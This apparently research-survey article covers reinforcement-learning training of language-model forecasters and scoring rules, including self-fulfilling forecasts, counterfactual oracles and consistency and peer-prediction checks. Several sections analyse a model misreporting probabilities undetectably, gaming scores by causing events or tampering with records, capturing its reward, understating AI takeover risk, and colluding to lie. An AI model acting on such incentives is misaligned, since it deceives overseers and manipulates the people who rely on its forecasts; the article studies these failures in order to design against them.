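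The test covered 230 events from March to May 2026. Training reduced the Brier score of the model, GLM-4.5-Air, from 0.731 to 0.626 (95% interval 0.574 to 0.677) on Forecast-Dojo and from 0.612 to 0.528 on the FutureX benchmark. Claude Sonnet 4.6, set to high reasoning effort and given the same tools, scored 0.624 and 0.497 respectively on the same benchmarks. The Polymarket crowd still forecast much better. On Forecast-Dojo, it typically gave the actual outcome about 1.5 times the probability that AlphaBet did, down from 2.1 times before training.

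A second version kept a notebook of evidence and beliefs from one forecast date to the next, but did slightly worse, at 0.630 on Forecast-Dojo. Ye and colleagues suggest this is because each forecast earned a reward only for its own date, so the model got no credit for notes that helped it later.

To find out where the gains came from, they saved the articles that the model had found before and after training. They then had several models forecast from the saved articles without any tools:

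| Model making the forecast | Articles found before training | Articles found after training | No articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air before training | 0.702 | 0.686 | 0.801 |
| GLM-4.5-Air after training | 0.642 | 0.628 | 0.765 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.649 | 0.638 | 0.763 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.623 | 0.612 | 0.725 |

Every model forecast better with the articles found after training, by 0.011 to 0.016, so the trained model's searches helped other models too. GLM-4.5-Air gained more from using the articles better. Given the same evidence, it improved by about 0.06 after training, roughly four fifths of the total change from 0.702 to 0.628.

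The model made more than half of that 0.06 improvement even without articles to read. In that case, training improved its score from 0.801 to 0.765. Equal probabilities would have scored 0.771, better than the untrained model, so the untrained model must have been overconfident. Much of the improvement in reporting may therefore have come from making less confident forecasts when it knew little. That makes its forecasts more trustworthy, but it doesn't require a better understanding of events.

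### Paying for a right answer as well as a good probability

AlphaBet chooses among listed options. When a model has to come up with the answer itself, as in the question about Ukraine's prime minister, the reward also affects whether it offers an answer at all. Chandak and colleagues compared three rewards for such questions. In the table, *q* is the probability the model states for its answer, and *b* is its real probability that the answer is right:

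| Reward | If right | If wrong | Expected reward | Best *q* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1 | 0 | *b* | Any |
| Brier | 1 − (1 − *q*)² | −*q*² | 2*bq* − *q*² | *b* |
| Accuracy plus Brier | 2 − (1 − *q*)² | −*q*² | *b* + 2*bq* − *q*² | *b* |

When the reward depends only on accuracy, the stated probability does not affect it, so the model has no incentive to report its real probability. Chandak and colleagues' model became poorly calibrated under this reward. Its average score under the Brier formula in the table was negative, which is lower than it would have scored by stating 0% for every answer.

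The Brier reward alone improved accuracy and calibration, but it led the model to answer "Unknown", with a probability close to 0, on about 40% of questions. This happens because a model that honestly states *q* = *b* has an expected reward of *b*². If its best guess has a 5% chance of being right, the expected reward for giving it is 0.0025, compared with 0 for answering "Unknown" at 0%. The model therefore has almost no incentive to look for a plausible answer to a hard question, or to give one it already has.

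Adding the accuracy point raises the expected reward for an honest guess to *b* + *b*². For the 5% guess this is 0.0525, 21 times the reward without the point. With this reward the model answered "Unknown" on only about 4% of questions. On the 207 validation questions it was more accurate than with the Brier reward alone, and its Brier score was about the same.

The sum still rewards truthful probabilities, because the accuracy point depends on which answer the model names and not on the probability it states. For any given answer, the expected reward is highest at *q* = *b*, as with the Brier score alone. Naming the answer the model considers most likely gives the highest expected reward, because *b* + *b*² rises with *b*. If all the samples in a GRPO group name the same answer, they all earn the accuracy point or all miss it, so it cancels when the algorithm subtracts the mean.

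The guarantee covers the answer and the probability together. A model trained this way will name someone it thinks has only a 5% chance of being the right person, and this is honest only because it also states the 5%. If an application shows users the name without the number, the guess will look like a plain assertion. Answering "Unknown" would be safer in that setting, though it would withhold a guess that could have been useful.

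In one example from Chandak and colleagues' training run, the model's score improved even though its answers stayed wrong. The question was which country would face a new 25% US tariff by the end of July 2025, and the correct answer was India. Before training, the model answered South Korea at 85% and scored −0.72. After 400 steps it gave the same answer at 60% and scored −0.36. After 800 steps it gave a different wrong answer at 30% and scored −0.09. The score rose entirely because the model had become less confident.

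In another example, the model had to predict which Australian state besides New South Wales a storm would affect. After 400 steps of training, it reasoned about how to maximise its Brier score, then wrote, "I need to be honest about my confidence." It gave Victoria a 60% chance, and Victoria was the correct answer. The scoring rule was working as intended, but here the model was honest because honesty would score well.

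### How good the forecasts are now

Chandak and colleagues used the combined reward to train OpenForecaster, an 8-billion-parameter model. It correctly answered 33% of their 302 test questions, which covered May to August 2025 and had no listed options. Its Brier score was better than that of gpt-oss-120b, a much larger model, but several large models were more accurate. It also did worse than gpt-oss-120b on 449 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus.

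Ye and colleagues had mixed results when they applied the method to GLM-4.5-Air and let the trained model search for its own evidence. Its score improved on FutureX, from 0.612 to 0.583, but worsened on Forecast-Dojo, from 0.731 to 0.765. It made 8.3 tool calls per forecast, compared with 12.4 before training, so it had less evidence. The scoring may also have disadvantaged the model, because it gave a probability for only one option and the researchers divided the rest equally among the others.

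Afifi and colleagues, like Ye and colleagues, included the search for evidence in the training. Their model scored 0.254 over 265 questions and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.256. That difference is negligible, though their October 2026 paper presents it as a win over every frontier model they tested. Both scores are slightly worse than the 0.25 that a constant forecast of 50% would get, and the market's prices scored 0.189.

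Afifi and colleagues kept only questions with a market price between 10% and 90%, which made the set hard. Difficulty alone cannot explain a score above 0.25, though, because a perfectly calibrated forecaster that forecasts *p* has an expected penalty of *p*(1 − *p*), which is never more than 0.25. Unless the models were unlucky, their forecasts were still too extreme. Training did reduce the calibration error from 0.185 to 0.128, and the share of questions on which the model submitted a forecast rose from 79% to nearly 100%.

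The strongest systems now do about as well as excellent human forecasters. The main comparison, the Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench, ranks AI systems against superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments. Earlier in 2026, the institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* reported that superforecasters led the best language models by 0.017 on the Brier score and projected that the models would catch up in November.

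Parity seems to have come sooner. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, combines several models with searches for recent news. A test of whether it and the superforecasters were equally accurate gave a *p*-value of 0.41, so the data are compatible with no difference or a modest one in either direction. The superforecasters last made forecasts for the benchmark in 2024, so the institute estimates how they would have done on newer questions, and it warns that this estimate becomes less reliable with time.

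Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the finding. The company sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but one of its objections is good. On some ForecastBench questions the models can see the current market price, and the forecasts of one older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. Afifi and colleagues similarly found that models shown the market price all scored between 0.186 and 0.215, close to the market's 0.189, and that hiding the price made the frontier models' scores worse by 0.055 to 0.075. A model that repeats the price can score very well without making its own estimate.

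Human professionals and AI systems have also answered the same questions at the same time, so comparing them doesn't require extrapolating from 2024. In its spring 2026 tournament, Metaculus compared a team of its ten best bots with ten professional forecasters on 99 questions. The professionals won by an average of 1.25 points per question, but the 95% interval runs from a 4.87-point lead for the professionals to a 2.37-point lead for the bots. A year earlier, the professionals had led by 20 points. In another Metaculus contest of about fifty questions, humans took the top two places and an AI system came third, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*.

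### Why a skilled forecaster can still misreport

A top score limits how far a model's reported probabilities can be from its real ones on the scored questions. If its beliefs are calibrated, misreporting every one by 30 percentage points would add 0.09 to its average Brier penalty, and few models could stay near the top of a leaderboard with that increase.

Smaller misreports are much harder to detect. Shifting every forecast by 10 points adds only 0.01 to the penalty, less than the 0.017 gap between the best models and the superforecasters earlier in 2026. The limit is also weaker for a model that knows more than its competitors. If reporting its real beliefs would give it a penalty of 0.05, it could misreport by 20 points every time and its penalty would rise only to 0.09. People comparing it with human experts would see an excellent forecaster and have no reason to suspect it was withholding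 anything.

A poor score is equally weak evidence of dishonesty, because the model may lack information. To measure honesty, researchers would need to know what the model believes independently of the forecast it submits, as the MASK benchmark tried to do for facts. None of the forecasting studies above did this.

Checking whether a model's forecasts are consistent with each other is a partial test of honesty that doesn't require any outcomes. A model that gives an event 70% and its opposite 50% cannot be reporting a single coherent belief. Chandak and colleagues ran such checks on questions that resolve as late as 2028. Their detailed results show that training reduced contradictions by 15% on a measure based on how much a bettor could profit from them, and by 4% on a statistical measure (the paper's main text gives 44% and 19%). But contradictions between an event and its opposite got worse,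 by 46% and 37% on the same two measures. These could be honest confusion, since a model may not have a settled belief about an event two years away. A model could also pass every check by misreporting consistently.

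## When a forecast can change its own outcome or score

Proper scoring assumes that a forecast does not affect the event. That assumption holds for tomorrow's temperature in Dallas, but not always for a bank or a share price, because people can act on the forecast.

### A forecast that causes a bank run

Suppose a newspaper publishes a model's forecast of whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use it to decide whether to withdraw their money. If the published probability is *p*, the real chance of a run becomes

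*r* = 0.1 + 0.8*p*.

Only a forecast of 50% stays accurate after people have read it, because 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.5. An honest forecaster who knew how readers react would publish 50%.

The average Brier penalty still has two parts, the error of the forecast, (*p* − *r*)², and the uncertainty of the event itself, *r*(1 − *r*):

| Published forecast | Real chance of a run | Error | Uncertainty | Average penalty |
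|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 80% | 74% | 0.004 | 0.192 | 0.196 |
| 100% | 90% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

Here the forecaster can lower its penalty by making the event more predictable, as well as by reducing its error. Announcing a 100% chance of a run is false and makes a run very likely, yet it scores much better than the honest forecast. If the forecaster announces a probability *p*, the average penalty is 0.1 + 0.6*p*(1 − *p*), which is highest at the honest forecast of 50%.

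Announcing 0% scores as well as announcing 100%, so the score gives the forecaster no reason to prefer preventing the run to causing it. If the bank were slightly weaker, so that announcing a probability p made the chance of a run 0.12 + 0.8*p, the expected penalty would be 0.08 for announcing 100% and 0.12 for announcing 0%. The score would then favor causing the run.

This can happen without the model planning it. If trainers published each forecast and rewarded it according to what followed, forecasts of 100% would receive more reward on average than forecasts of 50%, so reinforcement learning would make forecasts of 100% more common.

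### How far the best report strays from the truth

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) proved in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that this problem affects every strictly proper scoring rule. They count a forecast as honest if it equals what the forecaster believes once the forecast is out. For each such rule, there are cases with exactly one honest forecast in which a different forecast scores better. Under fairly mild assumptions about how forecasts influence events, the best-scoring forecast is almost never both honest and strictly between 0 and 100%.

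The Brier score shows why. Let *r*′ be the rate at which the real chance changes with the forecast. The average penalty then changes with the forecast at the rate

2(*p* − *r*)(1 − *r*′) + (1 − 2*r*)*r*′.

At an honest forecast, *p* equals *r* and the first term disappears. The second term is zero only if the forecast has no influence at that point or the real chance is exactly 50%. Otherwise, a small step away from honesty in one direction will lower the penalty. (In the bank example the chance is exactly 50%, but there the honest forecast is at the top of the penalty curve.)

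Even weak influence can distort the forecast. If announcing a probability *p* makes the real chance 0.7 + 0.2*p*, the honest forecast is 87.5%, with an average penalty of 0.109. Announcing 100% makes the real chance 90% and lowers the average penalty to 0.10, so the best-scoring forecast is wrong by 10 percentage points. That is the largest error possible at this strength of influence, according to Oesterheld and colleagues' bound for the Brier score.

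Oesterheld and colleagues also found a partial remedy for questions with two outcomes. They constructed scoring rules that keep the error of the best-scoring forecast as small as the designer likes, provided the designer knows a limit on the forecast's influence. But the reward for accuracy then varies enormously from one probability to another. A human forecaster might earn a few cents for accuracy near 50% and millions of dollars near 67%, and a model trained this way might learn little about events near 50%. They proved that every rule with such a guarantee has this defect, and that with three or more outcomes no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

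### When several forecasts would come true

In Oesterheld and colleagues' own version of the bank run, readers react in a more complicated way, and forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each be accurate if published. All three are honest, so requiring honesty doesn't determine which one the model should give. The expected Brier penalty is 0.09 for 10% and 90%, and 0.24 for 60%.

Arun gives an example with more at stake. Several AI companies ask a forecasting system whether their competitors will keep to cautious release schedules. It predicts that most will speed up. Each company decides it can't risk being the only slow one, so they all speed up. The forecast was accurate, but mainly because the companies had read it, and a forecast of caution might also have come true.

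Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, argues that the danger is that the system can choose among the answers that would come true, and could learn to choose for reasons of its own. Heitzig doesn't object to influence itself, since people ask for forecasts in order to act on them. The proposed solution is for the system to report a range determined by a fixed rule. In simple cases, the range runs from the chance of the event with no forecast to the self-consistent forecast reached by repeatedly updating from that chance. If the first bank has a 10% chance of a run when nobody publishes a forecast, and updating from there leads to 50%, the answer would be "10% to 50%".

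This removes the choice, but the answer can be too wide to be useful. In Heitzig's main example, a founder asks about a startup whose chances could settle at 10%, 80% or 90%, depending on the forecast. A version of the rule that includes all three gives "10% to 90%".

### Scoring only the forecasts nobody reads

An older proposal removes the reward for influence altogether. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, describe a "counterfactual oracle", a system that answers questions and occasionally, at random, has its answer hidden from everyone. When that happens, an automatic process waits for the outcome and scores the answer. When people do read the answer, the system gets a reward of zero whatever happens. If *S* is a proper score and *I* is 1 for a hidden answer and 0 for any other, the reward is

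*R* = *I* × *S*.

The oracle is rewarded only when nobody reads its answer, so it gains nothing by influencing readers. Its best answer is its forecast of what will happen if nobody reads the answer.

That is also the main drawback. For the first bank, the oracle would report 10%, the chance of a run if there were no forecast. If the newspaper then published "10%", the real chance would become 18%. Heitzig objects that anyone reading such an answer already knows that its premise is false.

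Armstrong and O'Rourke measured this gap in a small experiment. They trained a network to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies, whose profits depended partly on any published forecast. A company that would otherwise have earned 6 earned 7.8 if the network published a forecast of 6. Training reduced the network's error to zero on hidden forecasts but not on published ones.

The method also needs many questions. If the system hides one answer in 100, only that question provides training, and users get no answer to it. Hiding more answers speeds up training but makes the system less useful. The outcome of a hidden question must still become known, so if the question is whether a treatment works, someone must test the treatment without having seen the forecast. Users also can't ask a second oracle the hidden question, because training would then reward the first for predicting what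 happens after people read the second one's answer. A forecast published by a rival company would cause the same problem.

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) proposes a variant that hides the answer only in the imagined world the system uses to choose it. Users can then read every real answer, but each is still a forecast for a world in which nobody reads it.

### Forecasting the result of each decision

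A forecaster can also give a separate probability of an outcome for each decision people might make, such as the chance of a bank run with and without a government guarantee of deposits. If the forecast affects the outcome only through that decision, it can't change the chance of a run under either choice.

A forecast can still influence the decision. In *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) adapt an older example in which one option has a 50% chance of success and another has 25%. The decision-maker chooses the option with the higher forecast. Honest forecasts lead to the first option and an average Brier penalty of 0.25. If the forecaster falsely gives the first option 20%, the decision-maker chooses the second, and the average penalty falls to 0.19. Nobody finds out that the 20% was false, because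 nobody tries the first option. Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules can't reliably reward correct forecasts in general settings of this kind.

One of their solutions is to score only the error and leave out the uncertainty. In the bank example, a forecast of 50% would then have a penalty of 0 and a forecast of 100% a penalty of 0.01, so the honest forecast would score better. But the scorer has to estimate the real chance, which requires at least two outcomes under the same forecast. This could work for hundreds of similar loans, but not for a single bank or election.

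In *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024), two or more forecasters compete, and each one's score is reduced by the average score of the others. Steering people towards a more predictable option would then give no forecaster an advantage, because it would help them all equally. In a toy simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes, this scoring prevented models from learning to manipulate the decision and reduced manipulation that other models had already learned. The proofs assume that every forecaster knows the true probabilities, which real forecasters never do.

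### Why the problem returns after replay

Replay avoids these incentives during training because the events are over. A model's forecast of last year's election can't change the result. In the formula above, *r*′ is zero, so the honest forecast again has the best expected score. Live training also avoids these incentives as long as nobody acts on the forecasts before they resolve.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a predictor that learns from a fixed set of data. Under its design rule, developers must not reward or select any version of the predictor for the consequences of its published forecasts. Even choosing between two saved versions by their accuracy in live use would break the rule, because the more accurate one might have done better by influencing events.

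Once people use the forecasts, two problems return, the first of which is error. A model that has learned only from forecasts nobody read might give the bank 10%, but the real chance would be 18% once people saw that number. Bengio and colleagues would have a separate program use the predictor to estimate what would happen if each possible number were published, then look for a number that would be correct once published. For the first bank, this gives 50%. If several numbers qualify, the program chooses among them by written criteria that outsiders can audit. For this to work, the predictor's training data would have to include examples of how people react to forecasts. The proposal is theoretical, and Bengio and colleagues do not test a trained system.

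The second problem is the incentive to influence events. Hudson lists several ways this incentive could return unintentionally. A model may have learned to search for whatever answer will score best, and may keep doing so when it knows its forecasts affect events. Competition can also favour manipulative models if customers keep the ones with the best live records.

Whether a model learns to forecast honestly depends largely on how developers train it on its published forecasts. Suppose a model starts by giving the first bank a 20% chance of a run, and its developers repeatedly retrain it to match how often runs followed its last forecast. Its forecast would move to 26%, then to 31%, and eventually close to the honest 50%. Oesterheld and colleagues show that procedures of this kind lead to honest forecasts under suitable conditions, because each round treats past outcomes as fixed. If the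 developers instead rewarded each published forecast by its own score, they would train the model to announce 0% or 100%.

Forecasts are also likely to influence outcomes more as they improve, since people have more reason to act on predictions from a forecaster with a good record. In *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, Harford (2026) notes that predictions are often attempts to shape the future, and finds it "not wholly reassuring" that powerful companies control the systems making them.

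### Tampering with the record and controlling the score

A self-fulfilling forecast changes the event, and the resolver then correctly records what happened. Arun describes two other failures that can occur even if the forecast doesn't affect the event.

| Failure | What changes | What the score then reflects |
|---|---|---|
| Self-fulfilling forecast | The event | An event that the forecast helped to cause |
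| Measurement tampering | The evidence about the event | A false record |
| Capture of the reward | Who gives the score | Whatever the new scorer wants |

Measurement tampering means interfering with the evidence that settles a question. The incentive resembles the one in the bank example. If a model estimated that an event had a 50% chance but could make sure it was recorded as having happened, the model could forecast 100% without penalty, whether or not the event happened.

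A model that only produces probabilities has few opportunities to tamper with outcomes. The risk is greater if the same system also acts in the world between its forecasts, or if developers use the forecasts to train another model. Suppose they reward that model whenever the forecaster predicts that the model will pass a future safety audit. That model would then be rewarded for anything that would make the audit go well, including corrupting the audit. Arun therefore advises against using forecasts as training targets in this way.

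Reward capture means that someone other than the developers gains control of the scoring. If the model predicts that the new scorer will reward something else, it no longer has an incentive to match its forecasts to the evidence, even when the evidence is accurate.

### Forecasting a loss of human control

Capture of the reward matters most for questions about whether AI systems will escape human control. Developers can score these forecasts as promised if the systems remain under control, but may be unable to if the systems escape.

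Suppose a model cares about its score, believes the chance of such a takeover is 40%, and expects nobody to score its forecast if the takeover happens. It can then be penalized only in the other 60% of cases, so its expected penalty for reporting a probability *p* is 0.6*p*², and its best report is 0%. A fixed penalty for missing scores wouldn't help, because it would be the same whatever the model reported. If the model instead expects the AI systems in control after a takeover to hand out rewards, its best report depends on what it thinks they will want. In either case, the developers could get a reassuring forecast from a model that believes the danger is serious.

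Replay can't correct this, because no past question about such a takeover has resolved "yes". Recursive forecasting can't either, because its final comparison might never take place. A credible warning could also lead people to take precautions that prevent the takeover, and the model would then score worse for having given it.

Arun suggests asking instead about earlier warning signs, such as the first failures of developers' measures for controlling AI systems. These questions would have to resolve well before any takeover, because shortly before one, the model might already expect its next rewards to come from the new scorers. Developers would also have to judge for themselves how closely the warning signs are linked to a takeover, since they could not safely rely on a scored forecast for that.

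## Testing what carries over to other questions

People will ask a trained forecaster many questions unlike those in its training set. Developers can test it on such questions in three ways.

Developers can test the model on subjects where the answers are already known, such as science exams. These tests are quick and show whether a habit learned on news events also appears elsewhere, but they cover only questions that overseers can already check. Developers can also save the model's forecasts of distant events and score them when the events resolve. This shows whether the model still forecasts well at longer horizons than its training rewarded, but the results take months or years. Finally, they can check whether the model's answers are consistent with each other. These checks need no outcome, so they work even on questions that will never resolve. A failed check reveals an error, but a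 model can pass every check and still be wrong about the world.

### Calibration on exam questions

Chandak and colleagues tested OpenForecaster, their model trained on news questions, on three benchmarks unrelated to forecasting. SimpleQA consists of short factual questions, GPQA-Diamond of hard science questions, and MMLU-Pro of exam questions from many subjects. The model had no articles to consult. On all three, it was better calibrated than Qwen3-8B, the model they had started from. In an earlier version of the paper, they also reported fewer hallucinations on SimpleQA.

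They suggest using the stated probabilities to filter answers, for example by replacing any answer below 10% with "I do not know". Good calibration alone doesn't make this work. Suppose two models each answer 100 questions and get 30 right. The first gives every answer a probability of 30%. The second gives 60 of its answers a probability of 5%, and 3 of those are right. It gives the other 40 a probability of 67.5%, and 27 of those are right. Both models are perfectly calibrated, but the filter replaces none of the first model's 70 wrong answers, while it replaces 57 of the second model's, along with 3 right ones.

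OpenForecaster's gains could be of either kind. Before training, Qwen3-8B averaged −0.009 on open news questions, under a score that gives 0 for always stating 0%. A calibrated model's expected score can't be negative under that rule, so Qwen3-8B was probably overconfident. If it was also overconfident on exams, it could have improved its calibration there just by lowering all its stated probabilities. Users would benefit from that, but the model would be no better at telling which of its answers were wrong. The model also had no obvious reason to misreport on these benchmarks, so the results are weak evidence about honesty under pressure.

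### Changes of format and date

Forecasting training did not even improve every kind of forecast. In the comparison of question formats, training on open questions alone did not improve yes-or-no forecasts. For the final model, Chandak and colleagues added 2,000 yes-or-no questions and found that the model had to train on them in separate batches to do well on that format.

It seems odd that better calibration carries over to science exams when better forecasting doesn't carry over to yes-or-no questions about the news. This may be because exam questions, like open forecasts, call for an answer and the probability that it is right, while yes-or-no forecasts call for the probability of an event. The model may have learned to rate its own answers without getting better at estimating probabilities in general.

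Chandak and colleagues also broke down their test results by month, from May to August 2025. Accuracy fell gradually, but the trained models stayed ahead of the originals throughout. This is mild evidence that the gain lasts as a model's background knowledge ages. It isn't evidence about long-range forecasting, because the models still had access to news from up to a month before each event. The August result is also based on only 47 questions.

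### Forecasting and truth-seeking

*Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not*, a study from Anthropic's AI Safety Fellows programme, tests transfer more broadly. It defines truth-seeking as a model's ability to challenge its own beliefs through reasoning, which is different from honesty. Its example is an imaginary chatbot in 1543, trained largely on church texts, that tells a user Copernicus is wrong. The chatbot is dishonest if it privately thinks Copernicus is probably right but fears angering a clergyman, whereas it is honest but not truth-seeking if it believes the Pope and looks no further.

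The study lists seven ways to fail at truth-seeking and tries to measure each:

| Failure | Measure |
|---|---|
| Hiding conceptual confusion | Ratings from an AI judge that uses debate |
| Shaping answers to be acceptable | The same judge |
| Repeating common wisdom | The same judge |
| Confirmation bias | Whether the model's current belief predicts the direction of its next update |
| Latent sycophancy | Whether its reasoning gets worse when the user first backs a false answer |
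| Inconsistent beliefs | How well another model can predict an answer from its answers to other questions |
| Vague claims | Whether the answer helps another model predict outside information |

The measure of vague claims didn't work. The judge's ratings correlated at 0.595 with human ratings on a set of difficult conceptual questions, but it is unclear whether this agreement would hold if a model were trained against the judge.

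The researchers then trained models on one measure and tested them on others. Training on forecast outcomes made the models' answers significantly more consistent, meaning that another model could better predict each answer from the others. Training for consistency on conceptual questions also made the answers to such questions less confused. The researchers report no other significant transfers. About half the time, training was useless or harmful outside its intended setting, and no transfer improved forecast accuracy.

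The result most closely related to honesty concerns acceptability. One of the study's examples is a request to design a sport in which athletes of different genders would perform equally well on average. A model that is too cautious about giving offence may refuse to name the physical differences that the design has to allow for. Reinforcement learning with the Brier score as the reward somewhat reduced this kind of behaviour, although the study does not list this reduction among the significant transfers. A method that used no outcomes, in which the model repeatedly rewrote each answer with its other answers as examples, also reduced the behaviour, so outcome scoring is not the only way to get this benefit.

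The study also tested whether standing instructions that improved forecasting also improved accuracy on academic review. The researchers averaged each instruction's results over about ten models and found no correlation between accuracy on the two tasks. That is discouraging, but changing a model's instructions is a much weaker intervention than training. Average Brier scores also ranged only from 0.215 to 0.235 across the instructions, and a modest correlation is hard to detect over such a narrow range.

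A different reward transferred much better. The researchers listed the considerations in human-written answers to open-ended questions and rewarded the model for the share it mentioned. The model then improved by very large margins on other subjects and measures, mainly because it learned to make use of longer reasoning. It even began to write its answers as forecasting reports with probabilities, although the training had nothing to do with forecasting. But following this training with Brier-score training worked poorly.

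Neither this study nor Chandak and colleagues report whether forecasting training makes a model less deceptive or less sycophantic. The study has a measure of latent sycophancy but doesn't list it among the things forecasting training improved. Someone could test this fairly easily, because *Gym-Like Environment for LM Truth-Seeking*, the software released with the study, includes both Brier-score training and a check for sycophantic reasoning.

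### Checking forecasts against each other

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that assigns the Democrats and the Republicans each a 60% chance of winning the 2024 US presidential election. Suppose nobody else can win, and the model has to trade at prices that match its forecasts. A bettor sells it two tickets for 60 cents each, one that pays $1 if the Democrats win and one that pays $1 if the Republicans win. The bettor collects $1.20, pays out $1 whichever party wins, and keeps 20 cents.

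Their arbitrage measure is the largest profit a bettor can guarantee under a trading rule based on the log score. A bettor who moves the price of an event from *f* to *p* gains ln(*p*/*f*) if the event happens and ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *f*)) if it does not. Here the best strategy is to move both prices from 60% to 50%:

| Bettor's gain | Democrats win | Republicans win |
|---|---|---|
| From moving the Democrats' price | −0.182 | +0.223 |
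| From moving the Republicans' price | +0.223 | −0.182 |
| Total | +0.041 | +0.041 |

The violation is therefore 0.041. It would be zero if the two probabilities added up to 100%. Paleka and colleagues count a check as failed at 0.01 or more, roughly what a model would get for giving an event a 50% chance and its opposite 60%. They call their other measure frequentist. It treats the forecasts as if they came from repeated simulations of the world, and calculates how many standard deviations they are from a consistent set.

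The checks cover ten logical rules. Among the models tested, all from 2024 or earlier, more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate. The correlation between the combined frequentist measure and the Brier score was 0.85 on questions from forecasting platforms and 0.66 on questions generated from news. Scores on a general knowledge exam were less strongly correlated with forecasting accuracy, at 0.55 and 0.38. Consistency on the conditional probability rules was the best predictor of accuracy. The rule that the probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 100% was an unreliable predictor, with a correlation on the arbitrage measure of 0.60 for the platform questions and −0.36 for the news questions.

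This suggests that making a forecaster more consistent might also make it more accurate. Paleka and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o-mini by generating related questions, collecting the model's forecasts for all of them, and replacing its original answer with the price a bettor exploiting the inconsistencies would have moved it to. After up to four rounds, the forecasts became more consistent on the rules used for the correction, but did not reliably improve on other rules or in accuracy. The experiment adjusted the model's outputs without retraining it, so training for consistency might work better. That training would have to avoid easy solutions such as always answering 50%, which is consistent for opposites and reworded questions. It fails on conditional probabilities, because a 50% chance of a storm and a 50% chance of a flood if there is a storm imply a 25% chance of both, while the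 forecaster would still say 50%.

Paleka and colleagues also built 3,000 checks from 900 questions that resolve in 2028. Chandak and colleagues ran OpenForecaster on checks from this work, without any news articles, and compared it with the untrained Qwen3-8B. Negative numbers mean fewer or smaller contradictions:

| Rule | Arbitrage measure | Frequentist measure |
|---|---|---|
| "A and B" is no likelier than A or B alone, and no less likely than they imply | −75% | −42% |
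| If A implies B, then B is at least as likely | −67% | −39% |
| Reworded questions get the same probability | −33% | −17% |
| The chance of A, times the chance of B given A, equals the chance of both | −15% | −2% |
| "A or B" is at least as likely as either, and no likelier than their sum | −12% | +28% |
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | +46% | +37% |
| All ten rules | −15% | −4% |

The team's summary, *OpenForecaster*, gives the same overall figures, so the 44% and 19% in the paper's main text are probably mistaken. The average violation for opposites rose from 0.043 to 0.063, which is like going from giving both an event and its opposite a 60% chance to giving both 62%. Consistency with the rule on the chance of two events happening together, which had one of the strongest links to accuracy in Paleka and colleagues' data, improved by only 15% and 2%.

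Forecasting training made long-range forecasts slightly more coherent overall. Researchers can check whether it also made them more accurate only after the events resolve, and only if someone has kept the forecasts.

### Scoring answers by how well they predict other answers

Peer prediction also needs no outcome, but it compares answers from different models. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) adapts it from research on getting honest answers from people when nobody can check the answers.

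In a talk on the method, Qiu and colleagues introduce it with a puzzle about how many times a circle of radius 1 turns as it rolls once around a circle of radius 3. The correct answer is 4, although 3 seems obvious. Someone who knows it is 4 can often guess that others will say 3, while someone who believes it is 3 is unlikely to expect anyone to say 4. A person who knows no mathematics could therefore identify the expert by checking which of the two predicted the other's answer.

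A participant could cheat by predicting others well and giving a false answer to the puzzle itself. The full method therefore asks only for the answer and leaves the predicting to a separate model, called the expert. To score Alice, the expert predicts Bob's answer twice, before and after seeing hers. Her score is

ln P(Bob's answer | Alice's answer) − ln P(Bob's answer).

Suppose Alice and Bob answer a yes-or-no question with no favourite beforehand, and each is independently right 80% of the time. If both are honest, their answers match 68% of the time. An expert who knows this gives Bob's answer 50% at first, then puts 68% on his answer being the same as Alice's. Alice gains 0.31 for a match and loses 0.45 otherwise:

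| What Alice does | Chance of a match | Her average score |
|---|---|---|
| Answers honestly | 68% | +0.07 |
| Answers at random | 50% | −0.07 |
| Reverses her answer | 32% | −0.21 |
| Reverses her answer, and Bob reverses his | 68% | +0.07 |
| Follows an arbitrary rule that Bob also follows | 100% | +0.31 |

Alice loses points if she lies alone, but not if everyone lies in the same way. If both say "yes" whenever the question has an even number of letters, and the expert doesn't realise, each scores more than four times as much as they would by being honest.

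Qiu and colleagues prove that if all participants and experts start with the same prior beliefs, honest answers are an equilibrium, meaning nobody can gain by being the only one to lie. They also prove an approximate version for differing priors, which requires many participants and experts, priors drawn from the same population, and limits on how far those priors can differ. Suppose one answer can change the probability of another by a factor of at most about 2.7, and priors also differ by at most that factor. For a question with four possible answers, it would then take over 1,400 participants and as many experts to guarantee with 95% probability that a lone liar gains at most 0.1. Smaller groups may work in practice, but the proof does not cover them. Neither proof covers people who collude to lie.

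The experiments used far smaller groups. Qiu and colleagues first trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. Retraining it on pairs of answers with high and low peer-prediction scores, without any correct answers, recovered most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert model had only 135 million parameters. Using a 7-billion-parameter model to judge the answers directly worked less well. In separate tests, such judges did worse than random guessing when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the deceptive model was over 100 times the expert's size.

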